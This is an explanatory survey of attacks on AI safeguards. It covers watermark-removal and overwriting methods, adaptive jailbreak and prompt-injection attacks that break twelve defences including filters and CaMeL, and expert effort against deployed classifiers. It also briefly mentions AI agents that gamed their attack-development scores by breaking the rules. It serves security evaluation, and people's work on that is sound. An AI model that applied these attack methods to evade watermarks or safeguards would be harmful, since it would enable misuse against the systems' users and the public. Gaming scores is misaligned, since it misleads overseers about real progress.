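Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without making the output significantly worse. A *weak* watermark only has to survive a stated set of changes, such as copying and pasting or a limited number of edits. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can do two things:

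- *Judge quality.* The attacker can tell how good an answer is as a response to the prompt, at least up to the quality that the marked model produces.
- *Make small changes.* The attacker has a program that alters an answer slightly. It may often spoil the answer, but it must have some minimum chance p of keeping the quality as high as before. Repeated changes must also be able to lead from any good answer to any other without falling into a fixed cycle.

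The attack is a random walk through the good answers:

1. Start with the marked answer and make a small random change.
2. Keep the new version if it is at least as good as the original. Otherwise discard it and try another change.
3. Repeat until the result no longer depends on the starting point.

The walk is like shuffling a pack of cards by random swaps. One swap hardly alters the order, but after enough swaps nobody can tell what the original order was. The final text is likewise practically independent of the developer's secret key. A detector with a false positive rate of f flags any text that is independent of the key with probability at most f, so the attacker's text escapes with probability about 1 − f. The developer could prevent this only by accepting a high f, which would cause the detector to wrongly flag the work of many human writers.

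The simplest version of the theorem guarantees about half that success rate, or 45% when f is 10%, because it assumes the walk works only from answers of at least median quality. A stronger assumption brings the rate close to 1 − f. The attacker doesn't need the key or even need to know which watermark the developer used.

The walk also doesn't have to preserve the text's meaning, as paraphrasing attacks do. A student who wants an essay that will earn the same grade may not mind if the argument changes.

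The assumption about small changes is the more doubtful one. Zhang and colleagues defend it by arguing that any prompt that allows a watermark must have many good answers, because a developer can't hide a mark in the wording if only one answer is acceptable. This doesn't show that small changes connect all those answers, or that the walk is short enough to be practical. The number of changes the attacker has to try is proportional to the length of the walk divided by p, and the theorem doesn't give that length for real text.

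In the experiments, Llama 2 7B wrote 200-token continuations of news articles under three watermarking schemes. To remove the watermarks, a smaller model replaced short stretches of the text one at a time, while GPT-3.5 and a model trained on human preferences checked the quality. GPT-4 then compared the attacked texts with the originals, on a scale from −1 (always strongly prefers the original) to +1 (always strongly prefers the attacked text).

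| Scheme | Average z before | Average z after | GPT-4's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram, a variant built to withstand edits | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| EXP, which keeps the model's word probabilities unchanged on average | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

After the attack, even a detector set to allow 5% false alarms would miss the average text. The preference scores show only a small loss of quality, but they cover only texts on which the attack succeeded. The damage is sometimes visible. One attacked essay was supposed to discuss the claim that beginners are more likely than experts to make important contributions, but it misquotes the claim as "the beginner is king".

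This attack is also less sensitive to length than a single round of paraphrasing. As texts grew beyond 400 tokens, the z-score kept rising for unattacked green-list text but levelled off for attacked text. If the attack had left the proportion of green tokens a constant amount above chance, as in the 55% example, the z-score of attacked text would have kept rising too.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to show that an attacker could succeed with weaker tools than the marked model. When they had the smaller model write whole continuations, GPT-4 strongly preferred the marked text in all 40 cases, so the attacker couldn't have used the smaller model instead. But the attack also used GPT-3.5, which was probably a better writer than the marked model, Llama 2 7B. An attacker with access to GPT-3.5 could have asked it for the text directly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the walk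 removes watermarks than that a weak attacker can carry it out.

The theorem covers every strong watermark that meets its assumptions, for text or images, with a public or secret detector, including schemes nobody has invented yet. It doesn't cover weak watermarks such as Unigram, which has a proof that it withstands a limited number of edits. The attack doesn't contradict that proof because it can make any number of edits. Zhang and colleagues expect weak watermarks to remain useful for keeping AI output out of training data, tracing exact copies of a text or image, and making cheating and misinformation harder, but not to stop a determined attacker. For disinformation, they suggest verifying where content came from, for example with cryptography, instead of checking whether an AI made it.

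### Guarantees against limited editing

A developer can prove that a watermark survives if the threat model limits how an attacker can edit the text. A language model uses random numbers to choose its words. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) replace those numbers with a codeword, a string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key but has a hidden structure. The detector recovers an approximate version of the string from the text and checks it for that structure. Because the code corrects errors, detection can still work when some of the recovered bits are wrong.

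Christ and Gunn proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly tell text with their watermark from the model's ordinary output, however many samples they collect. The watermark therefore can't make the writing noticeably worse. They also proved that it survives cropping, as well as random replacement or deletion of a constant share of the symbols.

Assuming random changes narrows the threat model considerably, because an attacker chooses which words to change. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) relates the strength of the code to the attacker's access. A code that withstands errors chosen by someone who has seen one codeword gives a watermark that withstands an attacker who has queried the model once. Withstanding an attacker who learns from many outputs, or who can run the detector, requires a stronger code. The paper considers only replaced symbols,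 not insertions or deletions.

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, found the exact share of altered symbols beyond which such guarantees stop. If the code uses q different symbols, the limit is

1 − 1/q.

For bits (q = 2), the limit is 50% because an attacker who replaces every bit with a coin toss changes about half of them and produces a random string that contains no information about the original. A detector that avoids false alarms has to treat random strings as unmarked, so it must miss this one. With four symbols, a random replacement matches the original a quarter of the time, which puts the limit at 75%. Francati and colleagues constructed codes that work at any rate of changes below the limit, so the limit is exact within this model.

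The limit applies to the encoded symbols, which can change a lot even when the picture barely changes. Francati and colleagues tested Gunn, Zhao and Song's image watermark, which is based on pseudorandom codes. Cropping a picture slightly and resizing it flipped about half of the hidden bits, and the detector could no longer find the mark. An attacker would typically have to rewrite much of a text to change half of its encoded symbols.

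Cropping shifts the picture, so the detector reads the bits in the wrong places. A detector that first estimated the shift might recover many of the bits, so this result doesn't show that cropping defeats every image watermark. Large tests of image watermarks can show whether such alignment helps in practice.

### Thirty-two image watermarks and 34 attacks

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test to date, with 32 watermarking methods and 34 attacks. Twenty-six of the methods are *post-hoc*, meaning they add a mark to a finished picture. The other six are built into the image generator, and most of these put a pattern into the random noise that the generator turns into a picture. The researchers set each detector to give one false alarm in 10,000 unmarked pictures and measured how often it still found the mark after an attack. They concluded that "no method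 is uniformly robust".

Some failures follow a shared feature of the methods:

- *No way to realign a picture.* Rotating a picture by an angle other than a right angle defeats many watermarks that withstand compression, blurring and small crops. Three methods with an explicit mechanism for realigning the picture (DWSF, MaskWM and DFT-Circle) held up better, although they embed their marks in different ways.
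- *Marks added to a finished picture.* In a regeneration attack, another image generator redraws the picture, replacing the mark with newly generated detail. Post-hoc methods are especially vulnerable to this. Built-in methods did better, above all Gaussian Shading and MaXsive.

Other weaknesses are specific to individual methods. METR, a built-in watermark, generally did poorly, probably because its message is only 10 bits long and a single wrong bit can matter. ChunkySeal hides 1,024 bits but was no more robust than methods that hide far fewer. StegaStamp was the most robust post-hoc method overall, but it changes the picture more visibly than competing methods do.

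A developer could use this evidence to repair a watermarking method. If rotation defeats the watermark, a reasonable next step is to add realignment, for example with SyncSeal, a separate tool that realigns pictures and works with any underlying mark. If regeneration defeats it, building the mark into the generator is more promising than adjusting a method that adds the mark afterwards. Only companies that control the generator can build the mark in, and doing so doesn't help a photographer who wants to mark a real picture.

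Built-in methods have done well mostly against attacks that were not tailored to them. Gaussian Shading was one of the two best methods against regeneration in WARP. In *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026) tested it with an attack by Müller and colleagues that uses a substitute image generator to work out how to change the hidden noise. The AUROC fell below 0.1, which means the detector usually rated the attacked pictures as less likely to be marked than ordinary ones.

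The score falls that far below chance because the attack drives the hidden noise towards the opposite of the expected pattern, while the detector checks only how close the noise is to the pattern itself. Zhu and colleagues therefore made the detector look for the opposite pattern too. They also let the position and timing of the mark vary with the content of the picture, because several earlier methods use the same pattern every time and an attacker can learn it from examples. Their watermark withstood three removal and three forgery attacks much better than its predecessors.

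Those attacks were static, however. The diagnosis is plausible, but someone who knows how the new scheme chooses its patterns would have to attack it to find out whether the repair works.

### Overwriting one watermark with another

Abud and colleagues also used each of the 26 post-hoc watermarks as an attack by adding it to pictures that already carried a mark. Most marks survived a second mark from a different method, except for a few that were weak against nearly every attack. But a second mark from the same method usually erased the first. The main exceptions were methods that use a secret key, when the second mark used a different key. Most of the neural network methods have no key, so anyone with the published program can overwrite their marks.

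*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) confirmed this on a smaller set of methods. Reapplying StegaStamp, Pixel Seal or Video Seal reduced detection of the original mark almost to zero, with less than half the visible damage of the strongest general-purpose attacks. StegaStamp therefore has a specific weakness that its high average in WARP doesn't show. Two other post-hoc methods, ZoDiac and RoSteALS, stayed above 50% detection whichever watermark the researchers applied on top. An attacker needs to know which method to reapply, but the researchers trained a classifier that identified the method from the image alone with 88% to 95% accuracy.

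The two studies disagree about built-in watermarks. Abud and colleagues found them practically immune to overwriting, but Bulychev and colleagues found that adding ZoDiac reduced detection of two built-in watermarks, Tree-Ring and Stable Signature, to nearly zero. Other overlays had little effect on either. Unlike most post-hoc methods, ZoDiac writes its pattern into a picture's hidden noise, as Tree-Ring does, which may explain why it interferes with Tree-Ring when the others don't. Abud and colleagues' finding holds only for the overlays they tried.

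Overwriting removes the original mark and puts the attacker's own in its place. In most cases the new mark can be read perfectly, so the attacker can claim to have made the picture. This defeats the purpose of watermarking for an artist who wants to prove authorship, but it may be harmless to a company that only wants people to recognise AI-generated pictures.

### Marking AI content in late 2026

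Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). The law requires the marking to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", so a proof that strong watermarks are impossible doesn't make the law impossible to obey.

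A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for several layers of marking, on the view that no single technique is enough. The layers included signed information attached to the file and an invisible watermark in the content itself. That view fits the evidence from WARP. Layers help most against accidental loss, such as when a website strips the attached information but leaves the picture intact, and less against someone who tries to remove every layer.

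Anthropic signed the code and began marking Claude's output worldwide in August, according to *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some users feared that this would make the writing worse, but experts rejected that claim, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Christ and Gunn's construction shows that a text watermark need not make writing worse, though a green list with a large δ can.

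Google's SynthID marks text, images, audio and video. When Google released the text version for general use in 2024, it warned in the documentation that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence, and that the mark works less well on factual answers, where the model has little choice of words. It also said that the system isn't designed to stop motivated adversaries directly. Google was offering, and describing, what *Watermarks in the Sand* calls a weak watermark, so a determined attacker who removes it doesn't refute Google's claims.

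The absence of a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, as Southern (2026) points out in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*. Suppose 50 of 100 essays are machine-written and a detector finds a mark in 30 of those 50. Of the 70 essays without a detectable mark, 20, or 29%, are still machine-written. Finding a mark is much stronger evidence than finding none if false alarms are as rare as 3 in 100,000, but the model may only have edited a student's own work, or someone may have forged the mark.

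Ball complains that most people who come across marked content have no access to a detector. Opening detectors to everyone would fix this, but it would also let attackers check whether each removal attempt had worked, and watermarks exposed to that kind of access need stronger codes. Whether to make a detector public depends on the watermark's purpose. A service that filters AI text out of training data can keep its detector private, but a label meant to inform the public is of little use if the public can't detect it.

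Someone determined to avoid a watermark can also use a model that doesn't add one. Sadasivan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that watermarking prevents misuse only if every major model has it. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights on their own computer can usually leave the watermark out, however robust other companies' watermarks are.

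## Twelve language-model defences broken by adaptive attacks

By 2020, research on image classifiers had shown that a defence can withstand every published attack and still fail against one designed for it. Many researchers still tested language-model defences only on fixed lists of known jailbreaks and prompt injections. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published adaptive attacks on twelve defences. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

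They chose defences that rely on a wide range of techniques, in four families:

- *Prompting.* Extra instructions remind the model what it should be doing. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an automatically optimised instruction against jailbreaks.
- *Training on known attacks.* Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself on examples of attacks.
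- *Filters.* Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate classifiers that flag suspicious text.
- *Secret checks.* Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the system twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If it attempts the same action both times, the action probably came from planted text.

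The attackers used existing general methods: three kinds of automated search, and a contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also succeeded at least 96% of the time against RPO, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. *AutoPI* (2026), by a second team, reports similar results, with white-box adaptive attacks succeeding more than half the time against each of the eight defences it tested.

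### The same defences around different models

Nasr and colleagues tested seven of the defences with several models on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. Agents are language models that can use tools such as email. AgentDojo places injections in the material an agent reads and automatically checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. The table gives attack success rates, except in the last column.

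| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
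| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defence. Someone who tested Spotlighting only on that model would have measured a perfect score and might have credited Spotlighting for it. The underlying model also explains the 1% figure for Spotlighting, which comes from a test that combined Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign's specially trained model. On Gemini, Spotlighting hardly affected even the static attack.

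The adaptive figures can't be used to rank the defences either. Nasr and colleagues say their numbers aren't necessarily comparable, because they followed each defence's own test procedure. Even within this table, Spotlighting does slightly better than PIGuard on GPT-5 Mini and much worse on Gemini. The search ran only once per scenario, and its results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

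PIGuard was relatively resistant, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would remain as resistant if tuned to raise fewer false alarms. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one limited part of a wider defence.

The test conditions favoured the attackers. The search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario and received the system's response to each one, along with the filter's confidence score when the defence was a filter. Successful attacks on Gemini typically took 13 attempts without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. The extra attempts are trivial for an attacker who can practise on their own copy of the product, but they matter more to an outsider who has to send each attempt to a stranger's inbox and never sees the result.

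The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in every one of them, while the search succeeded in 69%, but this compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search. The participants also didn't know that a defence might be present, so they adapted to the responses they saw but not to the defence's design.

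### How far the breaks reach beyond the twelve

The evidence is strongest against prompting defences. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without these defences. This would be expected if the added text is just another instruction that the model may or may not follow. The lower attack success rate for Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini could reflect a real benefit or one unlucky run, but it is still 47%.

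The results are evidence against training a model to resist attacks using only a fixed set of them. Image classifiers trained that way also failed, until Mądry and colleagues generated strong new attacks throughout training. Nasr and colleagues make this comparison themselves, and their results don't show that a similar method would fail for language models.

The four broken filters count as fewer than four independent tests, because three of them are small classifiers built on the same type of language model, BERT, and trained on similar mixtures of harmless text and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is proprietary. The failure of all four is consistent with the theorem that some models can't be protected by any fast filter, but none of the filters was as capable as the model it protected.

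Both secret checks assume the attacker doesn't know something, but they otherwise have little in common. MELON failed 76% of the time on one model even against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew the design. By Kerckhoffs's principle, its security should not have depended on keeping the design secret. Each idea was tested only once, so these results provide little basis for judging other secret checks.

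### Why safety training leaves gaps

These defences work in different ways, but most of them leave it to a language model to decide which text to obey. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why training a model to refuse doesn't settle this:

- *Competing objectives.* Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Some prompts bring these aims into conflict, and refusal doesn't always win.
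- *Mismatched generalisation.* A model learns language from a far wider range of text than its safety training covers. It can therefore understand requests in forms in which it never learned to refuse them.

Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design new jailbreaks for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. For each of 32 harmful requests taken from the developers' own safety tests, at least one attack worked on each model. They also tested 317 further requests, which they didn't look at until they had collected the data. At least one of their three best attacks worked for 96% of these requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. They counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking whether it was accurate, so some may have been useless to an attacker.

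They also tested the explanation by removing the supposed cause. One attack, which depended on instructions that conflicted with refusing, worked on 25% of the 32 requests to GPT-4, but on none when they reversed the instructions.

Their account predicts that making models larger won't solve the problem and may create new weaknesses. GPT-4, for example, could read requests in an encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't reliably read, and it answered about a third of the harmful ones. The account also predicts that training against one type of attack will leave others open. Claude v1.3 refused every request in the role-play attacks, yet other attacks worked on it. Finally, the account predicts that a safeguard less capable than the model will miss requests that only the model understands.

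The last prediction held in 2025, when Fairoze and colleagues got requests past small filters on commercial chatbots. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for the prediction about training, from attacks that combine techniques a model resists individually. Larger and newer models can still be broken. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public contest with 272,000 attempts in which all 13 frontier models failed at least sometimes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three models on the same set of jailbreaks and found that the newest, Fable 5.1, was the least robust.

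But these models are much harder to break than those of 2023. Success rates in the contest ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, and attacks on the three Anthropic models succeeded in 2.7% to 8.2% of the shared tests. Wei and colleagues had argued that size alone wouldn't help, so broader safety training could still make a large difference.

An attack that rarely succeeds on one attempt can succeed often over many. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some tasks are probably much harder to attack than others.

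Wei and colleagues had only indirect evidence for the two causes they proposed, because they couldn't inspect how the companies had trained their models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their account a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers don't understand well enough.

Prompt injection is possible because a model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Databases once had a similar weakness because programs pasted user input directly into commands. Narisetty and colleagues point out that programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's data separately, rather than by getting better at detecting malicious input. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so they argue that the separation has to happen outside the model.

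### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes this separation. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program: find the notes, summarise them, send the summary to the colleague.
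2. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no access to email or any other tool.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each action it checks a security policy, such as whether this recipient may read this data.

An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a second email to the program, because the planning model never reads the notes. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this property *control-flow integrity* in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). Untrusted text may affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't create a new branch. Like a certificate for an image classifier, this guarantee covers attacks nobody has thought of. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their tests because the attacks were certain to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. They add that these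 designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

The guarantee doesn't stop the notes from causing the quarantined model to write a false summary. Preventing leaks also depends on someone writing the policies correctly. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that labelling every piece of data isn't always enough. If the agent's next step depends on whether a secret is true, anyone who sees which step it takes learns the secret.

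Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as much text. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger loss on a benchmark of professional tasks, where CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, though only by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are even harder to protect, because the planning model has to prepare for every possible screen without seeing any of them. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that their design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models, and that deceptive elements on a web page could steer the agent into a harmful branch of its own plan.

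Several later tests found cases that CaMeL's design didn't fully cover. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents, each protected by CaMeL, so that one could give tasks to another. An injection in a database then caused the system to send private data to an outsider. The first agent had treated the database's contents as untrusted, but it included them in a message to another agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. CaMeL's guarantee depends on the user's request being trustworthy, but this one contained untrusted text from the database.

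They repaired this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the repair. The attacks were static, and none of them succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence. The 0% success rate is therefore weaker evidence for the repair than the argument that untrusted text can no longer reach a planning model.

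*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports independent tests of CaMeL with its security policies on and off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. Two other attacks succeeded when the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a program that did so, which gave control to whoever had written the file.

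*INFUSE* (2026) found no measurable benefit from a control modelled on CaMeL, but states that this result applies only to its own adaptation. It also found that MetaSecAlign reduced successful attacks. That test used a fixed set of attacks, however, and Nasr and colleagues had already broken MetaSecAlign with adaptive ones.

Adaptive tests of defences outside the model are still rare. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each action against a list of rules. Progent reduced the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handwritten adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They describe this as a single small test on a weak model. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran a cheap automated adaptive attack against ten defences and also found that some defences outside the model still gave protection. PIGuard, however, let through 28% of the adaptive attacks after blocking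 every static attack on the same model.

None of these results contradicts control-flow integrity for a single agent whose user makes a trustworthy request, but they show how many cases that condition excludes. CaMeL defends against prompt injection, and it also gives no protection against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

### Why a failed attack says less than it did for images

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on attacking and defending language models is in a worse state than research on image classifiers was. In the title of the version for a 2026 conference, they even say that the field is making no progress.

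One of their reasons is that harm has no formal definition, so a jailbreak may fail only because the judge set a high threshold for calling an output harmful. This is less of a problem for prompt injection, where a program can check whether the agent sent the email the attacker wanted.

Their other main reason, which applies to both, is that automated search misses attacks that people find. Gradients work well for attacking pictures, but text consists of separate words, the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited, and gradients are a poor guide to which word to change. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) still describes research on automated prompt injection as underdeveloped. Attacks developed on an open model also may not work on closed ones. The public contest's organisers released 95 attacks that had succeeded on a Qwen model, and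 none of them worked on any of the closed models.

The contest run by Nasr and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this matters. People broke all 29 shared scenarios, so the search missed 31% of scenarios that were certainly breakable. Suppose a reader thinks a new scenario has an even chance of being breakable, and one run of the search fails. If the search misses breakable scenarios at the same rate, the chance falls only to

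0.5 × 0.31 / (0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5) ≈ 24%.

A successful attack is as conclusive for language models as for image models, but a failed attack on a language model is much weaker evidence that the defence is sound.

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that newer models are clearly harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but see hardly any improvement in worst-case security. The 2026 results fit this view, since models resist most attempts but persistent attackers still succeed. This is progress if the goal is to make misuse rare, but not if a single successful attack would be catastrophic.

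To advance scientific understanding, Rando and colleagues recommend working on smaller, exactly defined problems. In image research, the limit of 8/255 on changes to each pixel provided such a definition. They acknowledge the objection that these limits were always artificial and that researchers now study real attackers.

### Attacks written by AI systems

If AI systems could write strong adaptive attacks, developers could test defences thoroughly without recruiting hundreds of people. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures this ability on defences for image classifiers, where a successful attack is easy to verify. It contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 that teachers had rewritten as clean exercises. An AI agent receives a defence's description and code and must produce adversarial examples that defeat it.

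In the paper's first version, the best agent succeeded on 21% of the research defences. A different agent succeeded on 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the research defences. In the final version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the research defences. These agents date from 2025, so the figures probably understate what current systems can do. The researchers caution that a success isn't a definitive break of the published defence, because they sometimes used simplified versions or suboptimal settings.

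*Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents the harder task of inventing better attack algorithms for language models. The agents started with more than 30 existing methods and improved on them by trial and error. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open model that developers can use as a filter, their best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 dangerous requests, compared with 48% for the best existing one. Against the larger MetaSecAlign model, it succeeded every time, while the best existing method reached 82% even after extensive tuning. The agents had developed that algorithm on unrelated models and for a different task, so it wasn't exploiting a quirk of MetaSecAlign.

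Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known methods, and the agents did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. Some agents tried to raise their scores without improving the attack, for example by using more text than the rules allowed. The algorithms also need white-box access, which an outsider may not have.

*Claudini* proposes that no one should believe claims about a new defence until it has survived attacks of this kind. This test would be far more demanding than a fixed list of old prompts, but a defence that passed would have withstood mainly recombinations of known techniques. *AutoPI* points out that even an adaptive test overstates robustness if it leaves out a technique that works.

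## Deployed misuse safeguards: the cost of breaking them and the decisions that follow

Knowing that attackers can break a chatbot's safeguards does little to help a company decide whether to release it, because attackers can probably break any alternative safeguards too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two years of tests in which the institute, a government body, posed as an attacker. It found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system whose safeguards it tested. If one such jailbreak were reason enough to withhold a model, companies could not have released any of these systems.

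The institute also found that some of these systems were far harder to break than others. A break shows only that misuse is possible. To predict what misuse will happen, the company needs to know how much work the break took, who would be willing to do that work, and what they could do with the answers.

### What the expert hours measure

The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second, about 40 times as long. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so comparing attack success rates would not have shown the difference.

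Part of the gap comes from work other people had already done. It took 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness in the first system, while the second required a new jailbreak. If someone published that jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only minutes, until the developer blocked it. The time an attack takes therefore depends on what is public and how quickly the developer responds, as well as on the safeguard.

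The figures also come from experts. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, but gives no estimate. And the two systems don't show how safeguards in general have changed, because the results vary so much with what the institute tests:

- *Developer.* Some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours.
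- *Type of request.* Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas. The same model could be much easier to jailbreak for other harmful requests.
- *Access.* Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any filters around it. The developer can't patch copies that other people hold.

A more capable model isn't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack contest, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the variation to how much work developers put into their defences. Developers can therefore make their models more robust by working more on defences, but a buyer can't assume that the newest model is the safest.

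### The record of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic protects its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard that took a lot of effort to build and to attack. It is named after a written "constitution" that lists which kinds of content are allowed and forbidden. Anthropic has a language model generate many examples of both, then trains classifiers on them to check users' messages and Claude's answers.

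Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak. According to the news site NeuronFeed, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make the model answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a jailbreak that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing power.

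Anthropic therefore changed the system, so the thousands of hours of testing were evidence about a stricter version than the one it could practically use. It first measured the new version's robustness on artificially generated attacks, then challenged people to break it, and they found one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that uses an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates an answer together with the conversation that led to it. The earlier version evaluated Claude's answers on their own, which attackers had learned to exploit. To save computing power, the successor first screens exchanges with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes, which takes much less computation. According to the United Nations University (UNU), the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and only those go on to the exchange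 classifier. The final decision combines both scores.

| Version | Testing by people | Universal jailbreaks | Refusals | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | more than 3,000 hours | none | high | high |
| Updated version | public challenge | one | 0.38% more | 23.7% more |
| Successor | more than 1,700 hours | none | 0.05% of traffic | 1/40 of a baseline exchange classifier |

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the successor with a simpler design in which an exchange classifier reads everything, not with the version in the row above, so the last column doesn't mean that the extra compute fell from 23.7% to a fortieth of that. The fall in refusals is easier to interpret. On a service with ten million harmless conversations a day, 0.38% would be 38,000 needless refusals and 0.05% would be 5,000.

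"None" in the last row also means only that no attack obtained answers to all eight test questions that were comparable in detail to an unprotected model's. An attack that obtained full answers to some of the questions, or vague answers to all eight, would not have counted.

How much do 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak establish? Suppose that every hour of testing had the same small chance of producing one, independently of the others. UNU gives the exact total as 1,736 hours. If testers found a jailbreak every 579 hours on average, the chance of finding none in that time would be

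e^(−1736/579) ≈ 5%.

So the test is fairly strong evidence that a universal jailbreak takes testers of this kind more than 579 hours to find. A skilled attacker who gives up after 20 hours would then have less than a 4% chance of success. But if people around the world spent 10,000 hours on it, a rate of one jailbreak per 579 hours would produce about 17, and if a finder shared one, everybody else might be able to use it.

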